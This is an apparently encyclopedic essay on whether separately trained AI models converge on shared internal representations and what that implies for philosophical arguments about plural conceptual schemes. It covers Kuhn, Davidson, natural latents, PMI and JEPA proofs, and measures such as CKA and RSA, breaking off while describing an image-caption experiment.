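# Representational convergence between AI models and the case against plural machine conceptual schemes

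## What is a conceptual scheme, and could machines have different ones?

Representational convergence is a growing similarity in how separately trained neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, encode the same items. Researchers have reported it among networks with different designs and training data, and even between image-only and text-only networks. The finding bears on an old dispute in philosophy, in which some philosophers hold that thinkers can sort the world into kinds in deeply different ways, none of them uniquely right. Artificial systems seem a natural place to look for such differences because they lack human bodies and a human upbringing. If capable systems still sort things alike, there may be less room for deep differences than those philosophers supposed.

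### Planets before and after Copernicus

A *conceptual scheme* is a system of concepts that a thinker uses to sort things into kinds and say what is the case. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, set out in the second century, counted seven planets: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. To them, planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars. They did not count the Earth because they thought it stood still while everything else went round it. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, the Sun and the Moon stopped counting as planets, the Earth became one, and the other five remained.

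The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, used this case to argue that more than a belief had changed. On the Ptolemaic sorting, the Copernican sentence "planets travel around the Sun" would imply that the Sun travels around itself, and it would leave out the Earth's motion, which was the main Copernican claim. A Ptolemaic astronomer could replace "planets" with the names of the six Copernican planets, but that list would omit Uranus, which the Copernican sentence covers even though nobody had yet recognised it as a planet.

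Kuhn held that a speaker can't simply add a second word for the Copernican kind of planet, because of his "no-overlap principle", which says that two terms for kinds may not share members unless one kind falls wholly inside the other. The principle allows "dog" and "mammal" because every dog is a mammal, and "dog" and "cat" because no animal is both. The two kinds of planet share five members and neither contains the other, so a speaker who wants the new kind has to redesign part of the old vocabulary. The principle looks too strong as a general rule, since some pets are reptiles and neither of those kinds contains the other. It is more plausible for kinds that are rival ways of classifying the same things for the same purpose, as the two kinds of planet are.

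Kuhn thought that people on one side could learn to understand the other. A historian can learn the Ptolemaic vocabulary like a foreign language, and then use both vocabularies without being able to translate everything from one into the other. Kuhn also argued that only parts of the two vocabularies differ, because they must overlap in major ways for anyone to use the first to start learning the second. He borrowed an example from linguistics. The sentence "the cat sat on the mat" has no exact French counterpart, because French has different categories of floor covering. Whenever the English sentence is true, some French sentence with *tapis*, *paillasson* or *carpette* will fit, but no single French sentence fits every case.

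### Different, untranslatable, equally correct

One can easily draw a much larger conclusion from the planet case than it supports. The most modest conclusion is that thinkers have different concepts. For example, a sailor can tell ketches from yawls, while a non-sailor sees only sailing boats. Nobody disputes this, and little follows from it, because ketches and yawls both fall under the non-sailor's existing concept of a sailing boat.

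A stronger claim is that some sets of concepts are *incommensurable*, meaning that they cannot be fully translated into each other. The failure may affect a few terms, as with "planet", or all of them. Incommensurability is the usual sign that two schemes differ substantially. *Scheme pluralism* is the claim that there are, or could be, several substantially different conceptual schemes.

*Scheme relativism* is stronger still. It adds to scheme pluralism the claim that no scheme is uniquely correct, so what counts as true or real depends on the scheme. It rules out the view that Copernicus sorted the sky correctly and Ptolemy did not, which someone could hold while accepting everything Kuhn wrote about translation. This definition fits a standard pattern for defining relativism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which one thing, such as truth or justice, depends on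 and varies with another, such as a language, a culture or a conceptual scheme.

W. V. Quine thought of the conceptual scheme of science as a tool for predicting experience. He held that calling an alien scheme radically different only means that translation does not go smoothly. Kuhn held that schemes differ in some places in ways that prevent full translation, and that no scheme is itself true or false, although the world can still refute a hypothesis stated within one. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Donald Davidson rejected the idea of conceptual schemes, arguing that we could never judge that others had concepts radically different from our own. Davidson counted Quine among his targets, though Hossein Khani argues that Davidson misread Quine on meaning and translation.

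Davidson also argued that if we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are different, we cannot intelligibly say that they are one. So anyone trying to show that machines share a single scheme needs the notion of a scheme as much as the relativist does.

### Whether a machine could have a scheme

Whether machines could have different conceptual schemes depends on which account of schemes one accepts. Davidson identified schemes with sets of languages that can be translated into one another. On that account, a program that only sorts photographs has no scheme, and a chatbot that writes fluent English has the scheme of English speakers more or less by definition. Kuhn wrote that what he had been calling a taxonomy might "better be called a conceptual scheme", and took it to be the way a certain mental module operates. He thought a creature needs this module before it can have any beliefs, and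 supposed that it comes before language, exists in animals, and evolved first for the senses, most obviously for vision. Kuhn's account does not rule out a machine having a scheme, though it leaves open whether a machine has beliefs.

M. Beatrice Fazi has proposed that a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a passage, builds a self-contained "world" from the relations among words, without reference to anything outside it. Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against this proposal. Denson argues that users can recognise a model's errors only because they take most of its output to be about the same objects they talk about. The machine, however strange, must therefore belong to the one world we share with it. This seems right as a reply to the idea of a wholly separate machine world.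 But it does not rule out local differences like the planet example, and it relies on the text a model produces, whereas research on convergence examines the numbers inside the model.

### What a network does with its inputs

A *neural network* is a large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. The list passes through a series of *layers*, each of which performs a fairly simple calculation and passes a new list to the next. Engineers choose a *training objective*, a score for how well the network does some task, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers little by little to improve the score, so engineers don't write the calculations by hand. A language model typically has to predict the next piece of a text. An image model may have to fill in a hidden patch of a picture or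 name the object in it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers in image classifiers may come to detect edges, while later ones respond to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene.

A *modality* is a kind of data, such as images, text, sound or video. A *representation*, or embedding, is the list of numbers (a vector) that a network produces for an input at a given layer. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space that often has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, one for each number.

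Ramidi and Scharp (2026) stress in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that a single vector carries no information by itself. If engineers train the same network twice on the same data, from different random starting points, the word "cat" will get two different vectors. But its position relative to everything else will stay much the same, close to "kitten" and far from "truck".

An invented example with two-number vectors shows how this works.

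| Item | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| kitten | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| truck | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |

Comparing the raw numbers would match A with C, since they have the same vector for "cat", while A and B have different vectors for every word. We can instead compare the relations within each model by taking the inner product of each pair of vectors, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For "cat" and "kitten" in model A, this gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. Every vector here has length one, so a larger inner product means a shorter distance.

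| Pair | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat and kitten | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| kitten and truck | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| cat and truck | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0.8 |

Now A and B match perfectly, because B is A rotated by 90 degrees. In both models, "cat" lies 0.63 from "kitten" and 1.79 from "truck". In C, "cat" lies 0.63 from "truck" and 1.41 from "kitten". The pattern of distances between a model's representations is its *similarity structure*, and the table of inner products that records it is a *kernel*. *Representational similarity* is the degree to which two models' similarity structures agree. Many papers call this "alignment", which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human aims.

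The comparison also works between models that take different kinds of input, such as images and text, as long as someone pairs up the items. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared the kernels of image models over pictures from Wikipedia with the kernels of language models over the pictures' captions.

### From similar models to a single scheme

The hypothesis in that paper's title is that networks with different data, objectives and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Convergence* means that representations become more similar as models become larger or more capable, so two models can have similar representations at one time without converging.

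Huh and colleagues do not argue against relativism, and conceptual schemes do not come up in their paper. The nearest they come is a remark that their hypothesis is related to convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that science is converging on truth. The link to plural schemes comes from commentators, who draw it or discuss it, sometimes in order to resist it. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

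1. Separately trained models represent the same items more and more similarly as they become more capable.
2. Models whose representations are similar enough have one conceptual scheme between them.
3. The best explanation of the similarity is the one world that all of them model, and not a shared origin, such as the same training data or the same design.
4. So capable models will not have plural conceptual schemes.

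The first step is a question of measurement, and researchers already dispute it. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that convergence weakens substantially as the test requires closer agreement on the distances between items.

Showing that models with similar representations share a single conceptual scheme takes philosophical argument as well as measurement. Models A and B above have identical kernels, but the kernels do not determine where either model would separate one kind from another, or what any of the vectors is about. Landau and Keren emphasize the problem of what the vectors are about. Engineers call a vector a representation because it encodes something useful about an input, but philosophers usually also require an account of what makes an internal state stand for a dog, say, rather than the pattern of light the dog reflects. Agreement between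 two models does not provide this account, because both could be tracking the light.

The third step matters because pluralism is a claim about what there could be. If today's models resemble one another only because their makers trained them on much the same web pages, a machine trained on other data might have a different scheme, and the resemblance would not count against pluralism. Ramidi and Scharp accept that the models share a structure but trace it to patterns in human experience, which people pass on to the texts and pictures they make. They point out that the words for "dragon" in English and Portuguese have matching neighbours, the words for serpents and monsters, although there are no real dragons to explain the match. *Reality and Practice* also accepts the convergence and, in the spirit of Wittgenstein's later work, interprets it as convergence on a system of human use, under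 physical constraints. On either reading, what the models have in common comes to them at least partly through people, so a machine that learned from something other than the human record might not share it.

The argument doesn't need some of the metaphysics in the hypothesis's name, though. Ramidi and Scharp chiefly reject the idea that the shared structure captures reality at its most fundamental level, but the third step needs only a weaker claim. The world might force every capable learner to distinguish cats from trucks even if neither is fundamental.

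Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks. They allow that a program for predicting protein structures might share little with one that keeps a car in its lane, so plural schemes among narrow machines would not count against their conclusion. If the argument succeeds for general-purpose systems, it defeats relativism about their schemes only because relativism requires more than one scheme. It would not show that the scheme these systems share sorts the world correctly.

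## Why would different models come to represent the world alike?

Two networks can give the same answers and still encode their inputs very differently. An objective such as naming the object in a photograph scores only the network's answers, and countless encodings might lead to the right names. Anyone who expects convergence therefore has to explain why training should favour one encoding over the rest. Researchers have stated the expectation of convergence in at least four forms. Huh and colleagues have also given informal reasons for it and a short mathematical proof for an idealised case.

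### Four versions of the idea

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, no two networks are alike inside, even if they share the same data and design and differ only in their random starting values. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks have roughly the same internals, like the happy families in the first line of Tolstoy's novel. If so, joining the early layers of one good network to the late layers of another, with only a simple adapter between them, should lose little accuracy. Early layers from a better network should even improve a worse one. Bansal and colleagues found both effects in image classifiers. But the Anna Karenina scenario would also hold if successful networks were alike merely because people build them in similar ways.

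Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made a similar claim about the parts of networks. Their *universality hypothesis* is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. A *feature* is a direction in a layer's activation space that corresponds to some property of the input, such as a curve at a particular angle. A *circuit* is a group of features and the connections between them. They had found curve detectors in several image classifiers with different designs, but they called this evidence anecdotal, and it concerned only simple features. They also pointed out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could be highly correlated, so two networks could look alike on a set of photographs even though one detects fur and the other detects dogs.

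AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. It holds that the physical world lends itself to certain high-level summaries, that these are roughly the concepts people already use, and that many kinds of minds and machines will arrive at them. The AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) presents it as part of a research plan for understanding agency.

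Wentworth has since turned part of the hypothesis into mathematics. A *latent* is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain the observed data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent natural if it meets two conditions. *Mediation* means that, given the latent's value, the parts of the data are independent. *Redundancy* means that each part alone determines the latent. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 1,000 times. The loading is approximately a natural latent over the first 500 rolls and the last 500. Both batches give nearly the same estimate of it, and once we know the loading, the first batch doesn't help us predict the second. Temperature similarly meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of a gas.

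Their main theorem is about translation, and it starts from Quine's point that two theories can make all the same predictions with very different internal structures. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some data and agree on how to divide it into two parts. They may explain the data with different latents, provided that each person's latents account for all the dependence between the parts. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses, so anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. This follows because each part of the data contains the full information about her latent, and his latent has to carry everything the parts have in common.

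Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use any one part of the data as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each part alone determines hers. This is the redundancy condition. The theorem also allows for some error. For example, if every bias of a coin is equally likely beforehand, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side comes up more often in 1,000 flips, compared with one bit without that knowledge.

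Incommensurability is a failure of translation, so this theorem bears directly on the dispute about schemes. But some data have no natural latent, and the theorem does not show that a learner will use one where it exists. The only argument that it will is an intuitive one, that a system with limited capacity should tend to settle on a natural latent because it is the smallest summary that accounts for the link between the parts. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data in the same way, which a determined relativist would dispute.

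The Platonic representation hypothesis adds to the Anna Karenina scenario the claim that successful networks share a statistical model of the reality behind their data. Phillip Isola, who helped propose the hypothesis, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* that language and vision models agree because "they're both shadows of the same world". Agreement between modalities is important evidence for the hypothesis because shared quirks of the training data, which could explain why two image models agree, are less likely to appear in both photographs and prose.

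Safety researchers care about convergence because they want to know what goes on inside a model. If models share an *ontology*, meaning a set of kinds into which they divide the world, then findings about one model should carry over to the next. *Zoom In* raises the possibility of a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once for many networks. If different networks mostly don't learn the same features, researchers would have to study a handful of important models and hope that those stop changing every year. Wentworth and Lorell hope that natural latents could guarantee faithful translation between an AI's concepts and people's. Shared concepts wouldn't make a system safe by themselves, since it could still use them to do harm.

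### Shared, accurate or fundamental?

The word "convergence" can run together several claims, and Ramidi and Scharp have separated five of them.

| Question | Thesis | Other thesis it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do different modalities share a structure? | Representational alignment | None |
| Is the shared structure growing? | Convergent alignment | Representational alignment |
| Does it represent the world accurately? | Alignment accuracy | Representational alignment |
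| Is its accuracy growing? | Increasing accuracy | Alignment accuracy |
| Does it represent the fundamental structure of reality? | Platonic representation | Alignment accuracy |

They defend the thesis of a shared structure and reject the thesis about fundamental reality. They take no stand on the other three, though they grant that considerable evidence suggests the shared structure is growing. Most of the dependences are obvious, but one looks too strict, since a map can become more accurate and still be bad.

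Ramidi and Scharp hold that Huh and colleagues defend all five theses without really distinguishing them. That seems fair for the first four, but the fifth, about fundamental reality, is harder to find in the original paper, apart from its borrowing of Plato's cave. Huh and colleagues allow that the "events" in their theory may be only labels for matching up observations, with no further physical meaning. The blogger SE Gyges argues for something close to the fifth thesis in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposing that all information-processing systems approach "one and only one shared way of representing things", and that this way is correct and complete. But Gyges also reports that one of the original paper's authors had not meant to advocate wholesale Platonism.

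The case against plural schemes requires models to share more structure as they become more capable, but that structure need not be fundamental or even accurate. A scheme that every capable machine shared would still be a single scheme if it were wrong. But anyone who explains the sharing by the one world that all machines model has to assume that the structure is somewhat accurate, because the world would be a poor explanation of why machines share a badly wrong one.

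### Three pressures towards one representation

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why representations should become more alike. One is that fewer representations will serve for ten tasks than for any two of the ten, so training a model on more tasks narrows the options. Large amounts of varied data narrow them in the same way. Predicting the next word of any text on the internet amounts to many tasks at once, because continuing a recipe takes different knowledge from continuing a proof or a court judgment.

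Larger networks should also be more likely to represent the world alike. Suppose one representation is best for the usual training objectives. Small networks may be unable to compute it, so two of them can learn different substitutes. Larger networks can compute a wider range of functions, so they are more likely to get close to the best representation, even if their designs differ.

However, a larger network can also fit the same data in more ways, which might make networks represent the world less alike. Deep networks tend towards simple fits, partly because engineers often penalise complicated ones and partly because ordinary training favours simple ones anyway. In response to the problem, Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency is stronger in bigger networks.

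Ramidi and Scharp object that these pressures explain why the shared structure might be growing, but not why it exists at all. This seems only half right, since a shortage of good solutions would also make models similar at a single time. A more serious problem is that models can succeed at the same tasks with different similarity structures. In the earlier example, model A has "cat" at (1, 0), "kitten" at (0.8, 0.6) and "truck" at (−0.6, 0.8). Suppose every second coordinate is multiplied by 3. A later layer that computes weighted sums of the coordinates can still give exactly the same answers if it divides its second weight by 3. But "kitten", which used to be closer to "cat" than to "truck", is now 1.81 from "cat" and only 1.52 from "truck". No number of tasks of this kind would favour one version over the other, so any preference between them would have to come from simplicity.

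Simplicity, in turn, depends on the basic words one starts with. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue", which in Ramidi and Scharp's version applies to things that are green and observed before 2050, or blue and not observed before then. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. "Green" looks simpler than "grue" to us, but someone whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would need a complicated definition for "green". Ramidi and Scharp use the example to argue that familiar concepts may not be fundamental. It also raises a problem for explaining convergence by a pressure towards simplicity, because a network's design plays much the same role as a basic vocabulary. Networks of similar design may find the same fits simple, and their agreement would then come partly from that design rather than from the world.

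### From co-occurring events to a shared kernel

Even if the pressures are real, they leave open what the representations are approaching. Huh and colleagues offer "one concrete candidate", which they derive for a simplified world as follows.

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, Z, which follow some unknown probability distribution.
2. An observation function turns each event into a piece of data, such as an image or a word. The same event always gives the same data, and different events always give different data. In other words, observation is *one-to-one*.
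3. A *positive pair* consists of two observations that occur close together in time. A *negative pair* consists of two observations picked independently, from any times. A positive pair has the members a and b with probability P(a, b), and a negative pair has them with probability P(a) × P(b).
4. A *contrastive learner* is a network that learns to tell positive pairs from negative ones. This one gives each observation a vector and scores a pair by the inner product of its two vectors.
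5. Suppose that positive and negative pairs are equally common. The odds that the pair (a, b) is positive are then P(a, b) to P(a) × P(b), and training reaches its best possible result when every score equals the logarithm of those odds. This logarithm is the *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, of a and b:

   PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance, and negative if less often. A different mix of positive and negative pairs only adds the same constant to every score. Suppose that words, like images, correspond one-to-one with events. Each word then matches exactly one image, and pairs of words have the same probabilities, and so the same PMI, as the matching pairs of images. The best text learner and the best image learner therefore have the same kernel, up to a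 constant.

There is also a technical condition, because not every table of numbers is a table of inner products. For example, no vector can have a negative inner product with itself. Huh and colleagues prove that suitable vectors exist if the world is "smooth" enough, which roughly means that an event must be very likely to recur close to itself and that different events must all occur near one another at similar rates. They admit the condition is somewhat strict, and think convergence probably doesn't need it in full.

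Suppose, for example, that the only events are sunshine (A), cloud (B) and rain (C), and that a camera photographs the sky every hour. Among pairs of neighbouring photographs, AA, BB and CC each have probability 0.20. AB and BA have 0.10 each, BC and CB have 0.08 each, and AC and CA have 0.02 each. Adding these up gives sunshine a probability of 0.32, cloud 0.38 and rain 0.30.

If the weather on each day were independent, sunshine followed by cloud would have probability 0.32 × 0.38, or about 0.122. The actual probability is 0.10, so PMI(A, B) is the natural logarithm of 0.10/0.122, which is about −0.20. Sunshine is followed by rain much less often, and PMI(A, C) is about −1.57.

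| Pair | Actual probability | Probability by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.20 | 0.102 | 0.67 |
| B, B | 0.20 | 0.144 | 0.33 |
| C, C | 0.20 | 0.090 | 0.80 |
| A, B | 0.10 | 0.122 | −0.20 |
| B, C | 0.08 | 0.114 | −0.35 |
| A, C | 0.02 | 0.096 | −1.57 |

These numbers determine the distances between the vectors. The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their inner products with themselves, minus twice their inner product with each other, so any constant added to all the inner products cancels out. For sunshine and cloud this gives 0.67 + 0.33 + 2 × 0.20 = 1.40, or 1.39 if the inputs aren't rounded, so the distance is 1.18. Now suppose a text learner is trained only on an hourly weather log that uses the words "sun", "cloud" and "rain", or their Finnish equivalents. It ends up with the same distances, because the pairs of words have the same probabilities as the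 pairs of photographs.

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real colours. They counted how often pixels of different colours occur within four pixels of each other in a set of small photographs, computed the PMI of each pair of colours, and arranged the colours in space to match these values. They also arranged 20 colour words using language models' vectors for them. Both arrangements roughly matched a standard map of which colours look alike to people. Colour is a favourable case, though, because each of the 20 words has its own region of colours, which is close to what the proof requires.

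### When a caption leaves something out

Most words do not match the world that neatly. Suppose the keeper of the weather log writes "grey" for both cloud and rain. "Grey" then has probability 0.68, and "sun" followed by "grey" has probability 0.12, so their PMI is the natural logarithm of 0.12/(0.32 × 0.68), or about −0.60. The text learner has only this value, while the image learner has separate values for cloud and rain.

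| Pair | PMI, images | PMI, text | Distance, images | Distance, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine and cloud | −0.20 | −0.60 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Sunshine and rain | −1.57 | −0.60 | 2.15 | 1.43 |
| Cloud and rain | −0.35 | 0.19 | 1.35 | 0 |

The merger loses detail and also changes which things are represented as similar. The image learner places cloud closer to sunshine than to rain, while the text learner places cloud and rain at the same point. More data or a bigger network would not remove this difference, because both learners have already done as well as they can.

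So far the text learner's concepts are only coarser than the image learner's, like those of the non-sailor who lumps ketches and yawls together. But the keeper of a second log might write "dry" for both sunshine and cloud, and "wet" for rain. The first log's "grey" covers cloud and rain, so it overlaps with "dry" on cloud, but neither contains the other, like the Ptolemaic and Copernican kinds of planet. Nobody could fully translate either log into the other, although both describe the same weather. If observation isn't one-to-one, learners can therefore have the kind of local mismatch that Kuhn described even when they observe the same world.

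Huh and colleagues say that their argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observation, and that two models cannot converge fully if they have access to different information. They ask how an image could convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that similarity will rise only to a ceiling, which depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. In a preliminary test, they had a language model shorten detailed captions to various lengths, and found that longer captions gave text representations closer to those of the images. This result is what they would predict, but it does not show how high the ceiling is.

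The computer scientist Alexei Efros, who advised three of the paper's four authors, doubts that the ceiling is high for most data. He told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions in the paper's main experiment contained very similar information by design, whereas people still go to art museums when they could read the catalogue. Ramidi and Scharp add that plenty of writing, such as novels, does not record observations at all.

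### How far the proof reaches

Lossy captions are not the only way in which real training departs from the proof. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, list four problems with the idea that models converge on a PMI table:

- Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets and modalities.
- Real vectors have at most a few thousand numbers, while the table would cover billions of items. The vectors could reproduce it only if it had a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and they know of no evidence that it does.
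- Some contrastive models, such as CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, also adjust the scale of their scores during training, and this changes what the best solution looks like.
- Many of the models that seem to converge, including large language models, are not contrastive learners of this kind.

Bangachev and colleagues prefer a different account, in which a model builds the vector for an object by adding vectors for its attributes. Two objects that share many attributes then lie close together in any good model, even if models disagree about larger distances. This account fits a wider range of models. However, it assumes a single table of which objects have which attributes, and someone who doubts that there is a single conceptual scheme would presumably doubt that too.

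*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives a newer theorem for another family of networks, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA learns to give similar vectors to two "views" that its designers have paired, while an extra term in its objective stops it from giving everything the same vector. Separately trained JEPAs end up with the same vectors, apart from a rotation, if observation is one-to-one, the pairs link the same events in every modality, and the best solution is unique up to rotation. The result follows because one-to-one observation only relabels the events, so all the networks are solving the same problem. If a network uses some of its dimensions for things private to its modality, such as camera angle or choice of words, no rotation can match those dimensions to another modality's.

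The choice of pairs matters a great deal in practice. In Balestriero and LeCun's experiments, a text network that learned from pairs of texts about the same image needed about 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction to reach the same similarity to an image model. This helps engineers who want convergence, but it also means that part of the agreement between two networks comes from a human decision about which items to pair. In the PMI proof, the length of the time window likewise determines which pairs count as positive. Two learners with the same photographs of the sky would have different kernels if one paired photographs taken an hour apart and the other paired photographs taken six months apart.

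Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects that the uniqueness condition usually fails in the case Balestriero and LeCun use to introduce their theorem, where both views show the same scene. Such pairs never link two different events, so training gives the network no reason to place any event near any other. Li's smallest example has three events and represents each with a single number. If the events are sunshine, cloud and rain, all equally likely, two networks could both score perfectly even though one places them at −1.22, 0 and 1.22 and the other places sunshine and rain together at 0.71 and cloud at −1.41.

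The objection depends on taking "one and the same scene" literally. The theorem's formal statement also allows pairs that link different events, and the theorem holds for these pairs as long as the best solution is unique. But Li also points out that captions violate the one-to-one condition, so the theorem does not cover the experiments with captions. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that a caption describes only part of a photograph.

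Under its assumptions, the PMI proof shows that two learners with no data in common end up with identical similarity structures, because both have to fit the same statistics. A relativist might have denied this. The result is stronger than some versions of the hypothesis require, since it covers every distance and not just which items are neighbours. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how such stronger and weaker versions fit into a single framework. But the proof describes only the end point for a perfect learner. It does not show that real models are approaching that point, which has to be measured.

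The one-to-one assumption matters most for relativism. It implies that every modality draws the same distinctions, so that wherever two images differ, the words for them differ too. Scheme pluralists deny that thinkers have to draw the same distinctions, and the proof offers no argument against this view because it assumes that the distinctions are shared. Only experiments on real models can show whether learners with different data draw the same distinctions.

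## How is similarity between models measured, and what did the first experiments find?

To learn whether two real models agree, researchers give them the same items and compare their similarity structures using a measure that yields a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) reviews more than thirty such measures, and two models that look identical on one can look quite different on another. Three measures matter most in the debate about the Platonic representation hypothesis.

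### Neighbours, kernels and ranked distances

*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the simplest of the three. For each item, we find the k items that lie closest to it in model A, do the same in model B, and work out what share of these neighbours the models have in common:

overlap(i) = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in model A, and the bars denote the number of items in both sets. Suppose k is 2 and the item is "dog". If its nearest neighbours are "wolf" and "cat" in one model and "cat" and "cow" in the other, the overlap is 1/2 because only "cat" is in both sets. The score is the average overlap over all items. If each item's neighbours were chosen at random, the score would be about k/(n − 1), where n is the number of items.

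This score depends only on which k items are closest to each item, not on their order or exact distances. Rotating all of a model's vectors or doubling their lengths therefore doesn't change it. If "truck" is already outside the k nearest neighbours of "dog", moving it farther away doesn't change the overlap for "dog".

*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole kernels. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing neural networks. In its most common version, we first shift each model's vectors so that their average is zero, and then compute the table of inner products for each model. If the two tables are K and L, the score is

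CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

where each sum runs over all the entries. The score lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if one table is a scaled copy of the other. Rotation, uniform scaling and shifting all the vectors together make no difference to CKA, but relative distances do, even between items that have nothing to do with each other. The largest entries contribute most to the sums, so CKA depends heavily on the broadest contrasts among the items.

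*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) proposed it for comparing brain activity with computer models, where nobody knows which brain cell should correspond to which part of the model. RSA avoids the problem by listing the distances between all pairs of items within each system and correlating the two lists. Researchers often correlate only the ranks. With m pairs and no ties, the formula is

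RSA = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's rank in one list and its rank in the other. The score runs from −1 to 1. It does not depend on exact distances, but it does depend on the order of all of them, near and far. Whether rotation matters depends on how one measures distance. It makes no difference to straight-line distances or to the angles between vectors, which are the usual choices.

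The toy models from earlier show how the measures can differ. Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees, and model C puts "cat" next to "truck". A fourth model is A stretched by multiplying every second coordinate by 3.

| Comparison | Neighbour overlap (k = 1) | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and stretched A | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.13 | −1 |

In the stretched model, "kitten" is still the nearest neighbour of both "cat" and "truck", but the nearest neighbour of "kitten" is now "truck" instead of "cat". Two of the three nearest neighbours are unchanged, so the overlap is 2/3. The closest and second-closest pairs have also swapped ranks, so Σ d² is 2 and RSA is 1 − 12/24, or 0.50. CKA falls much less, because "cat" and "truck" are still the furthest apart. Three items are far too few for a real test, since choosing neighbours at random would give an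 overlap of 0.5 on average.

### Should a stretch count as a difference?

Some researchers have argued that a measure should ignore stretching, since the next layer can reverse it without changing the network's output. Kornblith and colleagues object that such a measure gives every pair of models the same score when vectors have at least as many numbers as there are items to compare, because some combination of stretching and rotating will then generally turn any arrangement of the items into any other. They also point out that stretching affects how a network learns. Finally, they note that networks trained from different random starting points tend to have similar distances between items, which there would be no reason to expect if the distances were accidental.

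People comparing conceptual schemes have another reason to count the stretch as a difference, because it can change how things are sorted into kinds. If things are sorted by their nearest neighbours, "kitten" goes with "cat" before the stretch and with "truck" after it. The two networks could still behave identically, though, so it is not obvious that their concepts differ.

Kornblith and colleagues used CKA to compare image classifiers and found some early signs of convergence. Wider networks, which have more numbers in each layer, were more similar to one another than narrow ones were. But networks trained on different datasets were similar only in their early layers, not in the later ones, where one would look for anything like a concept of a dog.

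### Seventy-eight image models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues tested convergence across a much wider range of models. The current debate starts from their experiments, which other teams have since repeated and revised.

The first experiment used 78 image models. Seventeen were vision transformers, a design that cuts a picture into patches and relates the patches to one another. Sixty were convolutional networks, an older design that slides small pattern detectors across the picture. These sixty were trained on many different collections of real and synthetic images. The last model was an untrained convolutional network.

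To measure capability, they trained a simple classifier on each model's vectors for 19 tasks from a standard test of how well image models transfer to new work. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best result among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 photographs from Places-365, a collection of scene pictures, with k set to 10.

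As the hypothesis predicts, models that solved more tasks were more alike, while those that solved few differed from the capable models and from one another. However, the groups may also have differed in design and training data. If many of the weak models were trained on odd synthetic images and most of the strong ones on ordinary photographs, some of the pattern would reflect training data rather than capability.

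### Photographs and their captions

The second experiment compared models that take different kinds of input. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions, gave the pictures to vision transformers and the captions to language models, and again computed the overlap, with k set to 10. For example, if a picture of a harbour was among the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a lighthouse, they checked whether the harbour's caption was also among the ten nearest neighbours of the lighthouse's caption.

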